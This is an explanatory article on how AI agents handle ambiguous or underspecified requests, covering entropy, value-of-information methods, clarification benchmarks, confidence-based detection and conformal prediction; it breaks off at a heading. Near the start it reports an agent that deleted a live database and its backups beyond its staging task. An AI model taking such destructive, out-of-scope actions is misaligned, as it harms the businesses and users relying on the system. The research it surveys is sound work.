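# Asking Clarifying Questions When User Requests Are Ambiguous

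## What an agent does with an unclear request

A clarifying question is one that an AI agent asks its user before acting, because the request leaves open something that will decide whether the user accepts the result. For example, if a user says "delete the old reports in the shared folder," the agent could interpret "old" in at least three reasonable ways. It could delete every report from before a cutoff date. It could delete earlier drafts, even recent ones, and keep the latest version of each report. Or it could delete reports from closed projects and keep a five-year-old report that an active project still depends on. Each interpretation removes different files, and the agent can't tell from the wording which one the user meant.

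*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind at a company called PocketOS in 2026. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system that engineers use for testing. Its instructions didn't confine it to that copy, and it deleted the live database and the backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the system.

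### The terms

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the work is finished. An unclear request therefore matters more with an agent than with a chatbot. When a chatbot misinterprets a request, the user can see the wrong text and rephrase, but an agent may delete files before anyone notices the mistake.

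Every request leaves something open, but an underspecified request leaves open something that affects which result the user would accept. The request about the reports doesn't say in what order to delete them, for example, but the order doesn't matter to the user. An interpretation is a specific account of what the user wants that fits the request as worded, such as "delete all drafts except the latest".

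An ambiguous request is an underspecified request whose wording supports two or more distinct interpretations, such as one that refers to "old reports". Other underspecified requests leave out necessary information. In *AM-Bench*, a set of 48 tasks for testing agents, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote a file-counting task in both ways. The original asks for a precise count of lines. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary of the file, which could be a line count or a paragraph of prose. The incomplete version names the file without saying what to produce from it.

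### Belief and entropy

An agent with an unclear request usually knows something about what the user means. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "a flight to London" to show how much a short request omits, including the budget, the departure time and any view on layovers. But an agent that can see which flights the user chose before can judge some interpretations more likely than others. The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible interpretations. These add up to one and change as evidence and answers come in.

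Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a belief is. If the interpretations have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Suppose a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with two closed cabinets, each equally likely to be the right one. Each interpretation has probability ½, and the base-2 logarithm of ½ is −1, so the entropy is one bit. One yes-or-no question ("the left one?") removes all the uncertainty. The entropy would be zero with one cabinet and about 1.58 bits with three equally likely cabinets. If there are two cabinets but the friend nearly always keeps pots on the left, so that the listener is 90% sure the left one is meant, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits even though there are still two interpretations.

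The kitchen example comes from *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which about 120 people read short scenarios where someone told them to do something. They rated on a 100-point scale how likely they were to ask, to act, or to do something else. Going from one possible meaning to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points. Going from two to three didn't measurably raise it further, though people did become less willing to act directly. Ratings for asking also rose, by a smaller margin, when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer rather than opening the wrong cabinet. These are ratings of imagined situations, so the exact sizes deserve caution, but they suggest that people don't ask in proportion to entropy and that they care how serious a mistake would be.

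Entropy does not measure how much harm a wrong guess would do. An agent choosing between two equally likely names for a temporary file has one bit of uncertainty, the same as an agent choosing between two equally likely sets of files to delete permanently.

### The options

The most obvious response to an unclear request is to ask for clarification. Huang and colleagues count a clarification only when the agent explicitly asks the user, or whoever controls the agent, for information or permission. They do not count an agent double-checking its own work.

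Often the agent can look the answer up instead, without taking the user's time. It can open the shared folder, read the dates, notice that half the files have "draft" in their names, and perhaps find a company policy on how long to keep reports. But the files may not record what the user had in mind. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which run many web searches and write a long report with citations. They removed details that the user would have wanted in the query, such as the period or population of interest. The agents searched more broadly, but their reports met less of the original need. Wen and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to tell when more searching can resolve the uncertainty and when only the user can supply the missing information.

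A third course is to make a silent assumption, acting on the best guess without mentioning it. This is a good policy for most gaps in a request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, instructs the model to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

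The policy goes wrong when the request leaves unclear which object to act on. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 69 kinds of routine maintenance task, such as removing stale branches or rolling back a release, and varied only the wording of the instruction. The wording ranged from naming the target exactly to using phrases like "the old one", which, like "the old reports", could refer to several things. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did the intended thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with the exact wording to 8.6% with the ambiguous wording.

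The agent can also act and state its assumption: "I took 'old' to mean last year's reports and earlier." The user can then object, which helps a lot if the agent made a chart but very little if it permanently deleted something. Stating the assumption also doesn't make the guess any better. Wen and colleagues compared reports that declared an assumption with reports in which the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. In three of four conditions, the reports that declared an assumption had the larger loss of quality. Their explanation is that the gaps an agent notices tend to be the serious ones, which seems right, since the runs were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

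An agent replying in words can sometimes satisfy every interpretation of a request at once. In a second experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, a customer asks a bartender "What drinks do you have?" and the bartender may not know whether the customer wants alcohol. Participants who were unsure tended to list all the drinks when the bar had four, and to ask when it had eight. This approach doesn't work for deletions. In the shared folder, an agent would delete every file that is old in any sense, which is the worst result available.

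Finally, the agent can limit itself for now to steps it can undo. The *Model Spec* gives a similar example, in which a user wants to be rid of unread newsletters and old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends a reply that offers to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails so that the user can recover them. An agent with the shared folder could likewise move the reports it might delete to an archive and tell the user what it moved. This may break a colleague's link to a moved file, but that is a small problem compared with losing a report. The agent can also combine these options by reading the folder, setting aside the files that are old under any interpretation of the request, and asking about the rest.

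Agents mostly guess. In the study by Wen and colleagues, all three research agents most often answered without any sign that they had noticed missing information. Ji and colleagues found that their five combinations of model and harness asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs and refused outright in at most 2.5%. Some of their instructions were fully explicit, so even a perfect agent would not have asked every time, and two of the three models were small. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) plausibly attributes this guessing to developers training language models mainly to answer questions and hardly at all to judge when they need to ask one.

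### From the request to the answer

Handling an unclear request well takes five steps:

1. Notice the gap.
2. List the interpretations that fit the request, with some idea of how likely each is.
3. Draft questions and score them by how far the answers would narrow the list.
4. Weigh the best question against acting now.
5. Use the answer, which may mean acting or may mean going round again.

In the shared folder example, the agent notices that "old" could refer to date, version or project. Asking "Should I go by date, or remove only the drafts that a later version replaced?" would distinguish the first two readings. Asking "Are you sure?" would not help, because a user with any of the three in mind would say yes. The agent then considers whether the answer is worth interrupting the user for, and if it asks, it deletes according to the reply.

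Dong and colleagues turn most of this sequence into an algorithm. The agent starts with the request and an initial belief, then drafts a small set of questions. For each question, it lists plausible replies, estimates how well its best action would turn out after each one, and averages these estimates, weighted by how likely the replies are. The question's score is this average minus both the value of acting immediately and a penalty for asking. If the best question scores above zero, the agent asks it, updates its belief and repeats the process, up to a fixed number of questions. Otherwise, it acts.

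The algorithm has no separate step for noticing that information is missing, so it relies on the agent's belief about what the user meant. If one interpretation has all the probability, no answer can change the action, so no question is worth asking. An agent that never considered the reading by project will be confident, ask nothing, and delete the wrong files.

Most experiments test these steps with a user simulator, a language model that knows the hidden intent and answers the agent's questions in place of a person. A simulator lets researchers run hundreds of thousands of conversations and repeat the experiment, but conversations with real users would be more natural, as Laban and Hayashi (2025) concede in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*.

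### Origins

The idea that a question's value can be calculated is older than any of these systems. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) determines when a decision-maker should pay for an experiment before choosing by comparing the decision's expected result with and without the experiment's findings. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) developed this idea and criticized Claude Shannon's theory of communication, the source of entropy as a measure of information. Howard objected that a measure based only on probabilities, and not on consequences, cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker. The algorithm of Dong and colleagues builds on both works, with the user's reply in place of the experiment.

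In the 1990s, researchers on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the program can take the next step, applied this reasoning to office software. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that read an email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and used expected utility to choose whether to do nothing, ask, or go ahead. Robert Taylor had written in 1968 about how a librarian and a visitor negotiate what the visitor's question is, and later work on search engines addressed the same difficulty, that people often cannot state precisely what they need to know. Linguists studied the forms that clarification takes in conversation. Many early dialogue systems could easily determine what to ask because they worked from a fixed form. A telephone system for booking flights, for example, had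 spaces for the city, the date and the time, and asked about whichever space was empty. A language-model agent told to "delete the old reports" has no such form, so it has to work out for itself what information it needs.

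## What can be missing from a request, and how noticeable each gap is

Without a form to fill in, an agent needs some other list of what a request can lack. Researchers have drawn up many, but *Clarifying Ambiguities* (Tang, Soulier and Guigue, 2025) notes that none is widely accepted. Even the two main terms, "ambiguous" and "underspecified", mean different things in different papers.

### Ambiguity and underspecification

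*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. A request is ambiguous if it has several valid interpretations and each leads to a different but potentially complete answer. It is underspecified if it lacks information the agent needs to solve the task. By these definitions, "delete the old reports" is ambiguous, because the agent could finish the job under any of the three readings of "old".

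*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification differently. It treats ambiguity as a property of language, since words and sentences can have several meanings. A request is underspecified when the request and its context together don't settle which actions the user wants. If the shared folder contains a written rule that "old" reports are drafts that a later version has replaced, the word "old" is still ambiguous, but the request is no longer underspecified.

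Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, define underspecification mathematically, in a way that doesn't depend on wording. A question is underspecified when the known facts leave more than one possible answer. Its degree, k, is the smallest number of further facts that would settle the answer whatever those facts turned out to be. In one of their examples, an animal can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The agent can find out whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. Settling the answer in every case takes all three facts, so k is 3. But if the agent first learns that the animal has gills, it needs no more questions, because only the shark has them. Models tend to underestimate k. In logic problems with two missing facts, their estimates were too low about four times as often as too high.

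The definition by She and colleagues seems the most useful for an agent, because it requires the agent to read the folder as part of checking whether anything is missing. The definition in *LHAW* is harder to apply consistently, as some of the paper's own examples show.

### The LHAW study

LHAW stands for Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows. It is a method, from the data and testing company Scale AI, for turning complete task descriptions into incomplete ones and measuring the effect on agents. Pu and colleagues began with 33 office tasks and looked at which kinds of missing information made agents fail or produce varying results. They settled on four:

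- The goal is what the agent should produce. "Write the summary" doesn't give the subject, the reader or the length.
- A constraint is a rule, threshold or method for the work. "List top customers" leaves open what makes a customer "top".
- An input is the data, file or system to use. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't identify the dataset or its location.
- Context is background knowledge. "Send the report to the team" assumes that the agent knows which team, and whether to use email or chat.

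"List top customers" has several valid readings, and each gives a complete list. By the study's own definition, the request is therefore ambiguous rather than underspecified. The four kinds are still a good checklist.

The method starts with complete tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests agents on a wide range of connected tools, TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of real software repairs. A language model picks out the details in each task that the researchers could remove and gives each detail two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value. Guessability is how likely the agent is to recover the right value without help. Then

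priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

One task tells the agent to calculate employees' earnings from "april-attendance-data.csv", among other files, and to save the result as "april-payroll.xlsx". Using the wrong attendance file would ruin the result, so that filename has a criticality of 1. But an agent could list the folder and perhaps find the right file, so the filename's guessability is 0.5 and its priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The agent can't discover the output filename anywhere, so its guessability is 0. Since the agent would fail the task by using the wrong name, the priority is 1. These scores are a model's estimates on a coarse scale, so they are best used to choose which details to remove.

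The researchers can remove a detail from a request by deleting it, making it vague, or replacing it with a generic phrase. For example, one spreadsheet task asks for sky blue header cells and gives the exact color code. Deleting the detail leaves only an instruction to change the background color. The vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", and the generic version asks for "an appropriate color".

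Removing a detail doesn't always create a gap that matters, so Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each variant and recorded which of the task's checkpoints each run passed. They call a variant outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the runs ended in different states, and benign if every run reached the same successful result. They discarded variants that had become a different but complete task, such as "Find me all users" when the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34. Of 233 variants made by deleting details from TheAgentCompany tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 were new tasks.

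Sorting by trial is the study's best idea because it relies on a record of what went wrong rather than an annotator's impression of a sentence. However, the labels depend on which agents ran the trials. Without asking questions, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

#### Losses and recovery

The final set has 285 variants, all made by deletion. Agents attempted them with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user with access to the original task. The table gives the percentage of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first without the tool and then with it.

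| Model | Complete request | One detail missing | One missing, with questions | Two details missing | Two missing, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

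Three models have perfect scores in the second column because the researchers kept only tasks that those models could solve. Rerunning the complete requests would probably give slightly lower scores, so the true losses may be a little smaller than they look.

When Opus 4.5 could ask questions, its score rose by 13.2 points with one detail missing and by 41.9 with two. Four of the five models had higher final scores with two details missing than with one. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user has more to tell when more is missing, which explains a larger gain but not a higher final score. Two missing details may be easier to notice than one, but this is only a possibility because the one-detail and two-detail variants come from different tasks.

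Recovery was weaker on the other benchmarks. Averaged over the models, success on TheAgentCompany fell from 66% to 30% and recovered to 37% with questions. On SWE-Bench Pro it fell from 91% to 73% and recovered to 79%.

Success also depended on which kind of detail was missing. On MCP-Atlas, the five models' average success without asking was about 33% when a constraint was missing, 40% for an input, 43% for a goal and 83% for context. Agents usually seem able to do without context, though that figure comes from few variants. On SWE-Bench Pro, a missing goal did the most harm (61% success) and a missing input the least (84%). Missing inputs probably did the least harm because a coding agent can search the repository for a file the user didn't name.

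#### Who asks too much and who asks too little

GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 only 0.07, so GPT-5.2 asked the user more than twice as many questions for the same improvement. Frequent asking helped more on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and gained 22 points. Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

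Pu and colleagues also had a language model judge the runs that contained at least one question. It found too many questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs, against 8% to 22% for the other models, and too few in 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs and 21% of GPT-5.2's. The figures for too few questions understate the problem because they exclude runs in which the agent should have asked but asked nothing.

Agents somewhat adjust how often they ask questions to suit the user and the task. Over 300 runs, Sonnet asked 186 questions with the ordinary instructions, 266 when the instructions described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive. The 80 extra questions for the waiting user added only 2.3 points to the average share of checkpoints passed. Sonnet asked most often, about once per run, on outcome-critical variants with a waiting user, and least often, about once every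 five runs, on benign variants with a busy user.

All of these ask rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the instructions warned agents that the task might be missing critical information. Developers have also released newer versions of all five models since then.

### Gaps in the language

The four kinds in *LHAW* describe what a task needs, while linguists start with the words of the request. The question "Ok Google, what's the capital?" leaves out a component, the country or region that the word "capital" requires. A question about when "the Giants" last went to the playoffs has an unclear reference, because a football team and a baseball team share that name. A request for the "best" smartwatches has a vague standard. A question about when the First World War broke out leaves a perspective unstated, since the political and military answers may differ.

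These examples come from *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026), which groups unclear references with words that have several senses. For agents, it helps to separate the two, because a verb with several senses affects which action the agent takes, while an unclear reference affects what it acts on. In an example from She et al., a user asks an agent to "handle" a payment request and the agent pays it, although the user could have meant for the agent to reject it or just tell them about it.

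Models have trouble spotting these gaps even when asked to look for them. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle asked ten freely downloadable models to label 855 questions as fully specified or underspecified, about half of them underspecified. The model they chose as best overall got 71% right, and 77% on a smaller set that an expert had checked. It labeled 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, as underspecified, and 53% of those in FRAMES, whose questions require several facts. These shares are rough estimates because of the model's error rate.

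Missing information can lower a model's accuracy substantially. When a model rewrote underspecified questions to be complete, GPT-4o's score on one benchmark of search-engine questions rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. That model could see the correct answers, so the gain is an upper limit on what clarification could achieve.

Some gaps fit none of these types. Tang and colleagues include requests that are too narrow. For example, a person who searches for "mirror effect in small room" may want general advice on decorating a small room. The query has no ambiguous word or missing detail, but a good answer to it as written won't help that person. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) adds ambiguity that arises when a user answers a question vaguely or contradicts what they said before. *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that real work often has several gaps at once, and criticizes research that handles a single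 point of language at a time.

### Do missing facts leave a trace?

An ambiguity seems easier to notice than a missing fact because it shows in the wording of a request. An agent that reads "the old one" can ask which one is meant, but nothing in a request to send out a report hints at a rule that outsiders mustn't see it. If this were true in general, agents would hesitate more over ambiguous requests than over incomplete ones.

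Models appear more likely to refuse or ask when a parameter is missing than when the action is ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models pairs of tasks, one sound and one with a single fault that should make the agent refuse or ask. Among pairs where the model completed the sound task, the models held back on average in about 63% of cases when a parameter was missing and 48% when the action was ambiguous. The size of the difference is uncertain because the two categories used different tasks, with only 30 to 39 pairs in each. But 16 of the 17 models did better with the missing parameter, so the pattern is hard to dismiss.

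The tools may explain this difference. A tool for sending money has a field for the recipient, so an agent that doesn't know the recipient notices the gap when it tries to fill in the field. An ambiguous verb like "handle" is harder to notice because every reading of it leads to a command that works.

*AM-Bench* allows a comparison on the same tasks. Huang and colleagues made either the goal, the context or the constraints of each task ambiguous or missing, where their "context" includes what *LHAW* calls inputs. Nobody answered the agents' questions. Instead, the researchers estimated how much success would have risen if each agent that asked had performed as well as it did with complete instructions:

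| What was unclear | Success when ambiguous | Estimated gain | Success when missing | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | +6.6 | 12.5% | +24.1 |
| Context | 27.8% | +6.6 | 19.4% | +9.6 |
| Constraints | 33.7% | +3.1 | 0.0% | +3.2 |

With complete instructions, success was 76.5%. The gain depends both on how often agents asked and on how solvable the tasks were when they did, so it doesn't only measure how often agents noticed missing information. Still, the large gain for a missing goal suggests that agents often asked when they had no idea what to produce. They seem to have asked much less when the goal was vague but gave them something to work with.

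When a constraint is missing, however, the finished work does seem to give no sign that anything went wrong. Agents missing a rule finished the work in 77.5% of runs, about the same as with complete instructions, but they followed all the rules in only 4.7%. Every run that finished the work broke a rule. A user whose private files the agent opened would be unhappy even if nobody had told the agent not to open them.

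An agent is more likely to notice a gap when something in the request or the tools requires the missing fact. Whether the information is ambiguous or missing is a poor guide. "What's the capital?" requires a country, while a request with an unstated rule reads as complete. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) fits this explanation. In programming tasks, models most reliably asked the right question about numerical precision and units, which are explicit local requirements, and struggled with hidden logic and the order of operations. Contradictions also make problems easier to notice. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) found that search agents detect factual errors in a question more easily than unclear entities or criteria, probably because the evidence they retrieve conflicts with the error.

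*LHAW* found a similar pattern when it compared ways of removing information from requests. On tasks from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of variants when details were deleted, 27.5% when they were replaced with generic wording, and 19.2% when they were replaced with vague wording. Vague wording also produced more outcome-critical variants than deletion (173 versus 146). Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a deletion may let them notice that something is missing.

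That explanation is plausible but still a conjecture, because the comparison measured success, not how often agents noticed or asked. Automatic deletion can also leave strange text behind. Deleting "horizontally centered" from the spreadsheet task produced the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which any careful reader would question. A real user who forgets a detail usually writes a normal sentence, so the gap is probably harder to notice than in the experiment.

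Counting the questions agents ask also underestimates how much they notice. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it. Some of the agents that acted on an ambiguous verb may have seen both readings and picked one.

### The types compared

In the table, M marks judgments based on measurement and A marks those based on argument. Damage means the harm left after the agent makes its best guess. Most guessability entries are based on argument because the trials rarely show whether an agent that succeeded without a detail guessed it or didn't need it. The damage entry for unclear references draws on the maintenance tasks of Ji and colleagues.

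| Gap | Example | How noticeable | How guessable | How damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary" | High if missing, lower if ambiguous (M) | Low (A) | High (M) |
| Constraint | An unstated rule about private files | Very low (M) | Very low (M) | High, though the work looks finished (M) |
| Input | "The latest dataset" | Moderate (A) | Often high, by searching (A) | High on MCP-Atlas, low in code (M) |
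| Context | "The team" | Low (A) | Often high (A) | Low on MCP-Atlas, from few cases (M) |
| Missing component | "What's the capital?" | Fairly high, especially if a tool requires it (M) | Moderate, from location or history (A) | Depends on the action (A) |
| Unclear reference | "The old one" | Low in web search (M) | Moderate, from earlier messages (A) | High in maintenance tasks (M) |
| Word with several senses | "Handle the request" | Moderate (M) | High if one sense is much more common (A) | High if the action is permanent (A) |
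| Vague standard | "The best smartwatches" | Low in web search (M) | Moderate, from past choices (A) | Low for suggestions, high if the result must be exact (A) |
| Unstated perspective | "When did the war break out?" | Low (A) | Often high (A) | Usually low (A) |

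## Detecting a gap from the request and the model's confidence

An agent can look for a gap by examining the wording of the request, its own confidence, or the action it is about to take. These checks usually need only a few model calls, so they take less compute than sampling several interpretations and measuring how much they disagree. Comparing the checks requires a way to count their mistakes.

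### Missed gaps and needless questions

A missed gap is an underspecified request on which the agent doesn't ask. A needless question is one the agent asks about a clear request. The missed-gap rate is the share of underspecified requests on which the agent stays silent, and the needless-question rate is the share of clear requests on which it asks. If u is the share of all requests that are underspecified, then

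ask rate = u × (1 − missed-gap rate) + (1 − u) × needless-question rate.

Suppose four agents each receive the same 100 requests, of which 40 are underspecified and 60 are clear.

| Agent | Asks on underspecified | Asks on clear | Ask rate | Missed gaps | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 36 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Random | 24 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
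| Always asks | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The selective and random agents have the same ask rate, although the random agent chooses when to ask at random. The agent that always asks has the highest ask rate and misses no gaps, even though it doesn't detect them. The perfect agent has the lowest ask rate. An agent could also avoid every missed gap by asking "Are you sure?", because the two error rates don't measure whether the question was good.

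Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often evaluate these detectors with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen underspecified request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Perfect separation gives 1. Guessing gives 0.5, as does treating every request as unclear.

### Asking the model whether a request is clear

The simplest way to detect ambiguity is to ask the model whether the request is ambiguous. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) built an early detector of this kind, *CLAM*, with a version of GPT-3. They showed the model a few labeled examples, such as a question about the first woman to fly solo across "this ocean" (ambiguous) and the same question about the Atlantic (not ambiguous). They then added the new question, followed by "This question is ambiguous:", and used the probability that the next word would be "True" as the score. If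 the model classified the question as ambiguous, it asked for clarification before answering.

The test set had 200 trivia questions and a vague copy of each, made for example by replacing Judi Dench's name with "she" in a question about her birthplace. A correct answer earned one point, or 0.8 if the model had first asked a needless question. The ordinary model scored 34.3%, a model that always asked scored 48.3%, and CLAM scored 54.4%. Without the penalty, always asking scored 53.5% and CLAM 54.8%. Most of CLAM's advantage over always asking came from sparing the user needless questions, and its size depends on a penalty that Kuhn and colleagues admit is arbitrary. Instructing the ordinary model to ask when a question was ambiguous raised its score only to 37.5%, because it rarely asked.

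It's easy to see what is missing from a question about where "she" was born. *Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models on more natural questions, 1,000 of them from the AmbigQA dataset, of which human annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. In one condition, the researchers gave each model a definition of ambiguity and told it to classify the question. In another, they told it to answer the question, and a separate model checked whether the reply contained a clarifying question. The table shows results for six of the models.

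| Model | Labels ambiguous questions ambiguous | Labels clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

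Models recognize ambiguous questions far more often than they ask about them. GPT-4.1 labeled three quarters of the ambiguous questions correctly but asked for clarification on about three in a thousand. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often of the ten models, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, so its higher rate of asking is not evidence that it detects ambiguity.

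However, most of these models did not reliably tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4.1 also labeled more than half of the clear questions as ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly separated the two kinds. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it labeled a question as ambiguous, it would have annoyed users with many needless questions.

The annotators may have made some of these errors. When Huang and colleagues tested their classifier of underspecified questions, they left AmbigQA out of the main test because its annotators had applied inconsistent standards. But the annotators had also rewritten each ambiguous question into versions with a single meaning, and GPT-4.1 labeled 52% of those versions as ambiguous, which bad labels probably don't fully explain.

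Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ask rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. The passages did raise average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but an article about the Giants can't show which Giants the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* attributes the drop in asking to models taking the presence of passages as a sign that the question is answerable. Consistent with this, GPT-4o labeled fewer questions as ambiguous when it had passages, among both the ambiguous questions and the clear ones. One benefit was that Haiku's ask rate fell further on clear questions, from 5.4% to 0.5%. Still, the result is worrying for agents, which usually read a lot before they act.

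These low ask rates reflect the default behavior of models that have since been replaced. The agents in *LHAW*, whose instructions warned them about missing information, asked far more often.

Developers who can inspect a model's internals, which users of a closed model can't do, can check for signs of ambiguity there instead of relying on the model's output. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) trains simple classifiers on the numbers a model computes while reading a question, and looks for a few neurons that can separate ambiguous questions from clear ones.

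### Why an unsure model and an unclear request are different things

Another option is to ask a clarifying question whenever the model's confidence falls below some threshold. This confidence can come from the model's own written estimate, such as "I am 70% sure," or from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words (token-level confidence). Both measure the model's confidence in its answer, which depends on its knowledge as well as on how clear the request is.

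A model can be sure of its answer to an ambiguous question. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the later film will name Johansson with high confidence, and a user who meant the earlier one gets a wrong answer without warning. Tang and colleagues found that larger models generally knew more of the valid answers to such questions, but even the best model they tested knew substantially fewer than exist.

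A model can also be unsure about a clear request. Suppose a user asks which team finished fourth in Finland's second football division in 1987. The question has one reading and one right answer, but a model that never learned the final standings will spread its probability over several clubs. A clarifying question wouldn't help, because the user doesn't know the answer either.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Answers to Interpretations* that ambiguity is a reason to ask or hold back, while missing knowledge is a reason to hedge, use a tool or improve the model. Researchers call uncertainty from ambiguity aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. More training can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even a perfect model can't resolve an ambiguous prompt.

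An ambiguity may also make no difference to the answer. In an example from Nahum and colleagues, someone asks for the tallest building in the world. "Tallest" could refer to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. If the same building is tallest by both measures, an agent asked only for the name has no reason to ask which measure the user prefers, though it might have one if the user then asks for the height.

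A confidence threshold therefore misses gaps when the model has learned only one reading, and produces needless questions when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. It is difficult to separate ambiguity in the request from missing knowledge in the model. The best method that Nahum and colleagues tested uses possible readings of a request but not the answers, and its AUROC averaged only about 0.63 on three benchmarks.

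### Choosing the threshold with conformal prediction

When a model's confidence is 70%, it may be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time, so any confidence threshold chosen in advance is a guess. Conformal prediction instead calculates the threshold from past cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help.

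Given an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", a language model first proposes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The system adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed. It then asks the model which option is correct and reads the probability of each letter. The system compares letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

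The method needs N past cases in which a person has marked the correct option. It also needs a tolerated failure rate, ε. Then:

1. For each past case, take the probability p that the model gave to the correct option and compute the score s = 1 − p. A high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in place k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounding k up to a whole number. Call this score q.
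3. For a new request, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask the person to choose from the options that remain.

The guarantee is that

P(the correct option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε.

If the person always picks the correct option when the robot offers it, the robot chooses the right step in at least 1 − ε of cases.

#### A small example

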